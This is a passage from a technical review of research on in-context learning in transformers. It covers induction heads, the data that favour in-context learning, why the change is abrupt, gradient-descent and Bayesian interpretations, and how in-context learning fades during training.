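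The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict it. The fact that "seven" follows "plum" is in the context and not in the weights, like the meaning of "Burringo".

One layer of attention isn't enough, because in the first layer the key at position 2 comes from "seven" alone and doesn't indicate that "plum" came before it. Two layers can form the circuit in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another design, in which an early head finds the previous "plum" and copies its position, and a later head attends one place further on. Both designs predict "seven", so you can't tell from the prediction which one a network uses.

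### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than tokens near the start:

in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The score used here is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, though the paper's formal definition subtracts in the opposite order. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, averaged over many passages. The score stayed below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it hardly changed after that. This means that the probability typically given to the actual 500th token was at first at most 16% higher than that given to the 50th, and later about 49% higher. In large models, the rise took only 1–2% of training, and models of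 very different sizes ended up with about the same score.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the models' predictions changed accordingly. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

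A one-layer model, which can't form the circuit, never gained much in-context learning. But the timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues note that the models might have learned at that point to combine information across layers in general, which would have produced induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Most of the models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, which makes their similar timing less impressive.

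To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads would form more easily. They replaced the key at each position j with a blend of that position's key and the previous one:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Training sets the share s for each head. If s is close to 0, position 2 in the example gets the key for "plum", and a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the change. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, but it doesn't show what else large models use for in-context learning.

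Olsson and colleagues also disabled individual heads in their smaller models, in more than 50,000 tests. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also have layers called MLPs, which process each position separately. In small models with MLPs, the same tests gave only suggestive evidence, because attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning together. The researchers did not run these tests on their largest models. For those models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they rated it "medium".

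They did find heads in a model with 13 billion weights that passed the test with random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared again in another language. Another worked on a list where a month and an animal had the label 0, a month and a fruit the label 1, and so on. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier entries of the right type. An induction head can therefore do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show that such heads account for most in-context learning.

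### Which data produce in-context learning

Chan and colleagues looked for the origin of in-context learning in the training data. The handwritten characters in their training sequences had fixed labels, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels or by looking for the same character in the context. The researchers varied the data to see which method the model would learn.

Natural language is bursty, meaning that words cluster. A surname may be rare in a library but appear forty times in one chapter. In the bursty training sequences, three of the eight labelled examples showed the same character as the final example, which the model had to label. Another character also appeared three times, so that repeating the most common label wouldn't work. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models learned better in context and stored less in their weights. Raising the number of characters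 from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, because each one then appeared less often. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many characters, and in some models it faded later in training.

Making the characters harder to recognise also helped, which surprised the researchers. When each character appeared in 20 people's handwriting instead of as one fixed image, memorising was harder and in-context learning suffered less.

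Under all these conditions the models tended to learn in one way at the expense of the other, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others. They set the frequency of the character with rank x in proportion to

1/x^α

With α at 0, all characters are equally common, and the models learned only in context. With a high α, a few characters dominate, and the models lost in-context learning. With α at 1, the models memorized the most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1. The match is suggestive, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the details of training.

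These experiments changed the data and measured the resulting ability, but did not examine the circuit that produced it. Reddy (2024) examined that circuit in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, using a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. The network responded to burstiness, the number of classes and skew much as Chan's 12-layer transformers had, and it learned in context by forming an induction head. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model of an induction head that had only two adjustable numbers, one for attention to the preceding token and one for the strength of the match, and found the same responses to the data.

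In a later experiment, *Patterning* (2026) worked out which training tokens should affect induction heads, then changed how much those tokens counted in training. Giving the tokens less weight almost prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them more weight made the heads form sooner and become stronger.

### Why the change is abrupt

Induction heads appear suddenly, but their cause seems to build up steadily over training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to the heads and found that the influential samples were spread evenly over the whole of training, which is evidence against the heads being caused by some decisive text just before they appear. The researchers also replaced influential samples from the critical window, steps 1,400 to 1,500, with influential ones from earlier or later, and these consistently worked better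 than random samples. The heads went on developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain how this can happen. They illustrate it with a toy model in which several quantities multiply together. A simplified version has three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent moves a in proportion to

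bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each number therefore changes very slowly until the others have grown, and then all three rise quickly together. The parts of an induction circuit depend on one another in a similar way, since the marks are useless if no head matches them, and matching them is useless if the head doesn't copy the right thing.

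Singh and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers. Each sequence contained two characters with random labels, then one of the characters again. The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which made it right half the time. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99%. They then repeated the training with parts of the computation fixed at their correct values from the start, a method they call clamping. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of neurons precisely.

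| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Abruptly, with a similar curve |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Abruptly, over about 50,000 iterations |
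| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

The circuit thus has three parts, each of which the network learns more or less smoothly when the other two are in place. Copying affected the timing, although researchers had often assumed it was the easy part. Adding characters to the training data slowed only the learning of matching, while adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so researchers could not have identified the part responsible from the circuit's timing alone.

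Clamping shows which parts have to be in place, but not whether they form in a fixed order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies that order in a simplified transformer. Training can change this model in only 19 independent ways, however many weights it has, and in the paper's experiments three of these were enough for an induction head. The paper proves that if only those three can change, they always emerge in the same sequence. The total time they take grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume, among other things, that every weight starts at zero.

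Reddy also found that a change in the network can regularly precede the jump without being necessary for it. Before the jump, the network learned to pick at random from the eight labels in the context instead of from all 32, and began to attend more to labels than to characters. Reddy then trained a version that could not favour labels in this way, and the jump still happened. Reddy attributes the jump to three scores that the network learns one after another, each nested inside the next.

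Memorising can also delay the formation of the induction head. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a network that can predict some tokens from memorised pairs has less error left to correct, which weakens the gradient on the induction head.

### Function-vector heads

Copying can't solve most of the tasks that people give language models through worked examples. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the right answer, Lima, doesn't appear in the context. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that represent the task itself. Averaging the output of these heads over many prompts for the same task gives a list of numbers called a function vector. If researchers add this vector to a forward pass whose context contains no useful examples, the model often still performs the task. In GPT-J, some but not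 all of these heads were also induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than disabling random heads did. But some heads score highly on both measures, so they also disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, this reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

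This conflicts with what Olsson and colleagues proposed, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in models with over 345 million weights, though the gap shrank as models grew. A model may predict the end of a novel better than its beginning largely because names and phrases recur, and using that repetition requires different abilities from naming the capital of Peru. Induction heads therefore explain in-context learning well in small models and explain some of it in large ones, but they don't explain well how large models use worked examples.

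Induction heads may still play a part in how that ability develops. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early on, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

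Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help the more complex function-vector mechanism to form. They also consider that the heads whose induction scores fall may combine induction with something else, and score lower because their attention becomes more varied. They find this harder to reconcile with the damage from disabling function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them began as induction heads. The sequence is well documented, but it is still a conjecture that the first mechanism helps to produce the second. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

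The contrast also depends on what counts as induction. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the middle group of heads in Llama3-70B, which predict the next variable in a pattern such as ABA, can serve as function vectors. They suggest that function vectors may come from induction over abstract variables rather than particular tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes another kind of head, which copies whole concepts spanning several tokens. These findings partly support Olsson and colleagues' speculation that large models use a "fuzzy" version of induction, but the heads that do this are mostly different from the ones that pass the test with random tokens.

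### Disabling a head and changing its history

Experiments on small transformers support both a constitutive explanation of induction and an etiological one. Researchers tested the first by disabling heads in trained networks, and the second by changing the data, the architecture or part of the computation during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains why one kind of test can't replace the other. Disabling an induction head shows that a network depends on it at that point in training, but not that the network gained its ability because the head formed.

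In the transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Disabling the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and disabling any other single head made almost no difference. With the other seven disabled, the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then trained networks in which only one second-layer head was active from the start. Each of the eight could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. The extra heads made learning faster, even though the trained network hardly needs them. Someone who studied only the finished network might conclude that most of the heads were superfluous.

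A head can also do induction early in training and have largely stopped by the end. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head in three language models of roughly a billion weights at a series of points during training. All three models could do induction early on, but the heads responsible changed. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads began with scores of 165 and 156 and ended with 3 and 1. Searching only the final model would miss them, just as examining only Hinton and Nowlan's final population would miss the guessing.

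The extent of this turnover varies. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models with 3 billion weights that gained layers during training by copying existing ones. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the final grown model descended from early induction heads.

Earlier training can determine which heads become induction heads. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three runs without earlier training produced induction heads in 12 different places, none common to all three runs. When the runs began with a network already trained on English, induction heads appeared in only four places, three of which appeared in every run. The network with earlier training also predicted better at first. Its advantage peaked at about 30% while only it had induction heads, and shrank as the network without earlier training formed its own. Disabling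 heads would identify the ones that matter in any of these networks, but explaining why the same three recur requires knowing that the runs shared earlier training.

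## Whether the forward pass runs a learning algorithm, from 2022

Transformers can work out numbers that appear nowhere in the context, which an induction head can't do because it copies tokens that are already there. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on prompts that contained only numbers. Each example in a prompt was a list of 20 random numbers, x, followed by an answer, y, which was a weighted sum of them. The 20 multipliers, called coefficients, stayed the same within a prompt but changed between prompts. After the examples came a new list, and the transformer had to predict its answer.

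Statisticians call this task linear regression. The standard method, least squares, makes no error after 20 examples, because they are enough to determine the 20 coefficients. On a scale where always answering zero scores about 1, the transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its weights must contain a method for finding new coefficients, because memorised ones would not be accurate enough. Its training included 32 million sets of coefficients, but Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of these for each new prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 sets, was about as accurate as the first, although the best of those sets would leave an error of about 0.5.

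Several groups proposed that this method is gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network. The proposal can mean three things. Mathematicians can prove that some choice of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent. Experiments support the claim that small transformers acquire such weights in training. Researchers still dispute whether large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent.

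### Gradient descent in a layer of attention

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single layer of attention can take one step of gradient descent. Suppose that the context contains N examples (x_i, y_i), and that a model with coefficients w predicts each answer as w·x_i, the sum of the inputs times their coefficients. Its loss is half the average squared error:

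L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

The slope of this loss is

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

If the coefficients all start at zero, the term w·x_i disappears, and one step of size η down the slope gives

w′ = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

The prediction for a new input x_q is then

w′·x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

An attention head adds up values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are the inputs x_i, the query is x_q and the values are the answers y_i times η/N, the head's output is exactly this sum. The attention must be linear, meaning it uses the matches as they are. Ordinary transformers first apply the softmax function, which makes the matches positive and scales them to add up to 1.

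With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent moves the coefficient from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Attention does the multiplication in a different order. It first multiplies the query by each key, which gives 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and then outputs 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. Both methods get the right answer, since each y is twice its x, but the attention head never calculates the coefficient 2.

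More layers can take more steps. Each layer also predicts the examples' answers, subtracts its predictions from the actual answers, and passes the remainder to the next layer. A step size of 0.4 would leave nothing for a second layer to do here, so the table uses 0.2.

| Layers completed | What is left of the answers 2 and 4 | Prediction for the query 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
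| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent makes the same predictions by raising the coefficient to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers. They assembled a gradient step from simpler one-layer operations, such as moving numbers between positions and multiplying them. They did the same for ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients. So a transformer's weights can encode learning algorithms other than gradient descent.

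The forward pass may also run a form of reinforcement learning. Language models can improve an answer when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and a score for each. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) proved in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that attention can weight these attempts by their scores, much as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

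### What small transformers learn to do

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. Its weights, corrected for scale, also almost matched the constructed weights, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent made equally large errors. These similarities are strong evidence that the layer had learned to perform a step of gradient descent.

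Theory also predicts this result. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention* (2023) proved that such a layer can't do better than one step of gradient descent. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), theorems of this kind assume that the inputs follow a bell curve.

Deeper networks do better than plain gradient descent. Five layers of linear attention outperformed five gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related theorem by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best possible layer takes a "preconditioned" step, longer in some directions than in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if training inputs usually vary more in some directions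 than in others, a rule that corrects for this reaches the answer faster on typical prompts. The transformer's rule, like a learned optimizer's, is adapted to the training problems.

The match was worse with softmax attention. A single head couldn't reproduce one gradient step, but two heads came closer because each cancelled much of the error that softmax introduced in the other.

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers and found that models with different numbers of layers learned different algorithms. On problems with eight inputs, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent is therefore too simple, even for regression.

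Two algorithms can also make the same predictions by different means, so Akyürek and colleagues looked at the activations. They trained probes, which are small networks that predict a given quantity from another network's activations. On problems with four inputs, a probe could recover the sum Σ y_i x_i from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. This suggests that a deep transformer computes the coefficients, unlike the single attention head in the example above. However, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network might not use it.

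All these networks were trained on the same kind of regression problem they later had to solve, whereas language models are trained only to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In each sequence, a rule turned each element into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new rule, so memorising rules wouldn't help.

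The transformers still learned to do regression. Their early layers joined each element to the one before it, as the first head of an induction circuit does, which turned the sequence into pairs of inputs and answers. When the researchers supplied these pairs directly, a single layer of linear attention took one gradient step almost exactly. As in MAML, the step started from coefficients learned in training rather than from zero. In standard transformers with seven layers, the error fell as the context grew, almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm the researchers had derived beforehand. They had tuned this algorithm to predict well, not to match the transformers, which makes the agreement more convincing.

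The same transformers could then solve regression problems in their prompts without further training, but their predictions got slightly worse before they got better. This happened because they paired each example's answer with the next example's input, though the two are unrelated. They had trained on sequences in which each element is the answer to the one before it. Other researchers had seen this temporary setback in language models without knowing the reason. Explaining it in these transformers requires knowing both how the early layers form pairs and what kind of sequence the models trained on.

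von Oswald and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimizer, after Hubinger and colleagues. Its objective is to predict the sequence, which is also what training rewards, so it doesn't have the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues. They also note that nobody had yet established how far the finding extends beyond such controlled experiments.

### The dispute about large language models

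In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that in-context learning in GPT-style models is a kind of "implicit finetuning", in the words of *When Context Sticks* (2026). Finetuning means training an existing model further on new examples. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi replied that researchers had confused what transformers can do with what language models actually do.

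They tested the claim on LLaMA-7B, Meta's language model. They gave the model up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, either in the context or as finetuning data. They compared the ten tokens to which each version gave the highest probability. The lists from in-context learning and finetuning overlapped less than two in-context lists made with the same examples in different orders. Finetuning was also less accurate in most of their comparisons. On the news stories, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples, and it needed hundreds more to reach 69%.

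The order of the examples is a problem for the theory. A gradient step on all the examples together sums over them, so their order can't affect the result. But order affects LLaMA-7B's output a great deal, even more than it affects versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time.

The researchers also found that LLaMA's weights don't match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a model of LLaMA's size, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers that produce keys and queries to be zero, and LLaMA has far fewer zeros than that. In another model, GPT-J, in-context learning stayed about equally good over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one exact set of weights.

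These objections vary in strength. The argument about zeros applies only to one way of writing the construction. If a network stored the inputs and answers as mixtures spread over all its activations, the same calculation would need hardly any zeros. Sensitivity to order also doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent. In a language model, each position can attend only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that under this restriction, some constructions process the examples one after another and may never settle on the best answer.

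The comparison with finetuning is good evidence that in-context learning isn't the same as training the whole model on the examples. But the modest form of the theory predicts only a few steps of learning, in a much smaller model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by finetuning one part of a single layer, and acknowledged that they couldn't test every part where such a model might be. They also went through the examples 200 times, while a construction with one step per layer would allow LLaMA-7B only a few dozen steps. They concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, and the later evidence covered here doesn't settle it.

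### Recognising a task

Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows. That would explain why it needs so few of them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had worked out a theory of this kind. Documents usually keep to a subject and a style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer these from what it has read so far. A prompt with worked examples calls for the same inference. If c stands for a task, or "concept", then

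P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) P(c | prompt)

The model weights the answer under each concept by how well that concept fits the prompt. In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", the task could be to name the capital or the largest city. If the next example is "Australia: Canberra", only the capital fits, so the answer for New Zealand should be Wellington, not Auckland.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text generated from such hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, learned in context. As with language models, their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples. Since LSTMs learned too, the explanation doesn't depend on attention.

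This theory competes with gradient descent less than it seems to. It concerns which predictions a model should make, given what it met in training, while gradient descent is a procedure for making them. Regression shows how the two can coincide. With one coefficient, the best Bayesian estimate is

w = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + σ²/τ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers and τ² the variance of the coefficient between prompts. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), if σ² is five times τ², the estimate is 10/(5 + 5) = 1. One gradient step of size 0.2 also gives 1, so nobody could tell the two methods apart from this prompt. They differ when the inputs are larger. For (3, 6) and (4, 8), the Bayesian estimate is 50/30, or about 1.7, while the gradient step overshoots to 5.

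Akyürek and colleagues used this kind of difference to test their transformers. When they added noise to the answers, the transformers shifted towards smaller coefficients by the amount the formula requires. The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues found in their sequence models is also equivalent to Bayesian inference, given the right assumptions about the data. In both cases, the network can make Bayesian predictions and still compute them step by step.

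Language models fit the Bayesian theory less closely. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of heads for the next coin toss. If it generates that toss itself and adds it to the context, its estimate for the following toss may go up or down, but a Bayesian model's average estimate over many such runs should stay at 60%, because it has received no new information. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found violations of this rule in 2024 and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The 2026 paper extends their analysis and describes a stabilisation that makes a model's predictions coherent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the theory to large models more loosely, using one Bayesian model for both the effect of examples and the effect of steering, in which researchers change a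 model's behaviour by altering its activations directly.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a connection between context and weights that needs no assumption about the task. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to an MLP layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the output of attention without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. The MLP layer then gives the same result in either of two cases: the context is present, or the context is absent and someone has added

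ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the weights. With single numbers in place of lists and matrices, suppose that the weight is 4 and that the context raises the attention output from 2 to 3. The product with the context is 4 × 3 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 gives the same product, 6 × 2 = 12. The context has had the same effect as adding 2 to the weight.

The forward pass doesn't change the weight or calculate ΔW, so Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. (Some newer networks have layers that change their weights as they run.) In a ten-layer transformer, the team confirmed that the two calculations agree to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other positions and layers, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to the design of Google's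 Gemma models.

The equation redescribes the calculation but doesn't by itself show that the network learns from the context. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network starts with, when it can't yet learn from examples. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but point out that one can do this with any series of changes by choosing a suitable loss for each step.

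The update also depends on the query. If another query takes the attention output from 1 to 3, the weight would have to rise from 4 to 12 instead of 6. Real training on the examples would produce the same new weights for every query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single update that works well on average over up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer that did regression, this update also worked for queries not used to find it. For transformers in general, no single update exactly reproduces the context's effect on every query.

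Their other experiments bear more directly on learning. They compared the implicit updates in a transformer with the changes gradient descent makes to the same weights when it trains on the same examples. The two pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit updates didn't converge as the number of examples grew. The equation holds in both networks, so it is the improvement in predictions that indicates learning. This evidence again comes from regression.

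### A learning history inside the mechanism

In the three-layer example, a constitutive explanation of the final prediction, 5.25, has to describe what each layer does. The first layer raises the prediction from 0 to 3, leaving errors of 1 and 2 on the two examples. The second layer reduces those errors, and the third reduces what remains. These steps are also the history of how the network learned from the examples, so an explanation that left out the history would leave out the mechanism.

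A layer takes in all the examples at once, so the number of learning steps depends on the number of layers, not the number of examples. The process also loses information about the examples. After one step, the prediction depends on them only through the sum Σ y_i x_i, which is 10 for (1, 2) and (2, 4). The examples (1, 10) and (2, 0) have the same sum and lead to the same prediction. Once the sum is known, the examples make no further difference to the prediction, but they are still needed to explain why the sum is 10.

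Whether the forward passes behind GPT-3's sentence about the Burringo contain such a history depends on how large language models learn in context. If the models take something like gradient steps, the passes contain one in the same sense as the three-layer example. If the models instead recognise tasks learned in training, there is still a history, in which each entry in the prompt makes some tasks more likely and others less. The equation of Dherin and colleagues would hold in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

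## Competition between learning in context and learning in weights, from 2022

To find out whether a network is using its context or its weights, researchers build prompts in which the two lead to different answers. Suppose training always paired one handwritten character with the label 24 and another with the label 25. Researchers can swap the two labels in the context and then present the first character again. The network will answer 25 if it relies on the context and 24 if it relies on its weights.

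In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested the two kinds of learning separately. A conflict test instead shows which kind determines the answer when both are available. Researchers have repeated such tests during training and found that the result can change.

### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks under conditions that had strongly favoured in-context learning in Chan's experiments, but for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long. Each of 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, and every context contained labelled examples of the character the network had to label, so the network could answer from the context or from memory.

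The researchers tested in-context learning with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on characters missing from the context slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so someone watching only the loss wouldn't have noticed that the network was losing an ability. Transience is the fading of a strategy that a network acquired earlier. Chan and colleagues had seen it when some training sequences lacked the relevant character, which made memory necessary. In this experiment, in-context learning faded even though the context was always sufficient.

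Deeper networks showed no consistent difference. The decline was gentler with more characters and started later with the skewed frequencies typical of language. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had reported the effect in large language models, which they didn't test.

A penalty on large weights stopped the decline in in-context learning, at least for as long as the networks were trained, but the networks then learned little or nothing in their weights. The penalty helped when it applied to the MLP layers, where earlier work had located much of what transformers memorise, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. In-context learning also faded less in networks with longer lists of activations. These results suggest, though only indirectly, that the two kinds of learning compete for the network's capacity.

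In a 2026 replication with four runs, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same early rise and gradual decline. Networks that had grown from shallower ones, or that used the same layers repeatedly, relied more on context than ordinary networks of equal depth.

### The strategy that replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two attention layers to study the mechanism. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, followed by a third to label, which matched one of the two. In-context learning again appeared and faded, but recall from the weights alone did not replace it. The final network scored barely above chance unless the right label was in the context. When that label was present but attached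 to the wrong character, the network picked it 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The network had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only to select a label from the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The table shows how it differs from in-context learning, using an example in which training always paired X with 24 and Y with 25.

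| Labels in the context | Character to label | In-context learning | Later strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 24, Y = 25 | X | 24 | 24 |
| X = 25, Y = 24 | X | 25 | 24 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | X | 0 | A guess |
| Z = 24, Y = 25 | X | A guess | 24 |

The second row shows the conflict test. The network followed the context early in training and the memorised pairing by the end. Both strategies were present in between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

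The early strategy used an induction circuit, whose first-layer heads attended from each label to the character before it. By the end of training, these heads attended from each position to itself, so a label's position held information only about the label. The second-layer heads then matched the new character directly to its memorised label and, as before, copied that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues checked this by combining parts of the network from different points in training. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier copies of the network, and this made little difference to behaviour once in-context learning had begun to form. When they froze the first layer at a given point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on. The switch between strategies therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer. In his thesis, *Learning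 dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), Singh counts two of the induction circuit's three parts as shared.

The shared parts also help to explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers trained a network on labels that changed with every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels. That layer might have helped because it had once been part of an induction circuit, so they also tried second layers from a network whose data had only ever allowed the later strategy. Layers taken after 9.8 million to 31.5 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible, but those from much earlier or later did not.

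The slower strategy thus builds parts that the faster one can use, and later displaces it. Singh and colleagues call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Once a network had fully learned the slower strategy, in-context learning didn't appear even when the data allowed both.

### Four numbers and a change to the data

The researchers captured these dynamics in a small mathematical model, which extends their earlier one of three quantities multiplied together. In a simplified version with single numbers, let a stand for the first-layer part that in-context learning needs, d for the first-layer part that the later strategy needs, and b and c for the shared parts. Each works fully at a value of 1. The loss is

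L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Here μ is the error that remains when in-context learning works as well as it can, and α is the penalty for having both first-layer parts at once. With μ and α both at 0.1, as in the paper, the loss is:

| State of the network | Values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | All 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | a, b, c = 1; d = 0 | 0.1 |
| Both strategies | All 1 | 0.1 |
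| Later strategy only | b, c, d = 1; a = 0 | 0 |

In the full model, each letter stands for a list of numbers. The list for d is eight times as long as the list for a, so d takes longer to learn. In-context learning forms first and removes most of the loss. The remaining 0.1 of loss keeps increasing d, and as d grows, the penalty shrinks a back to zero.

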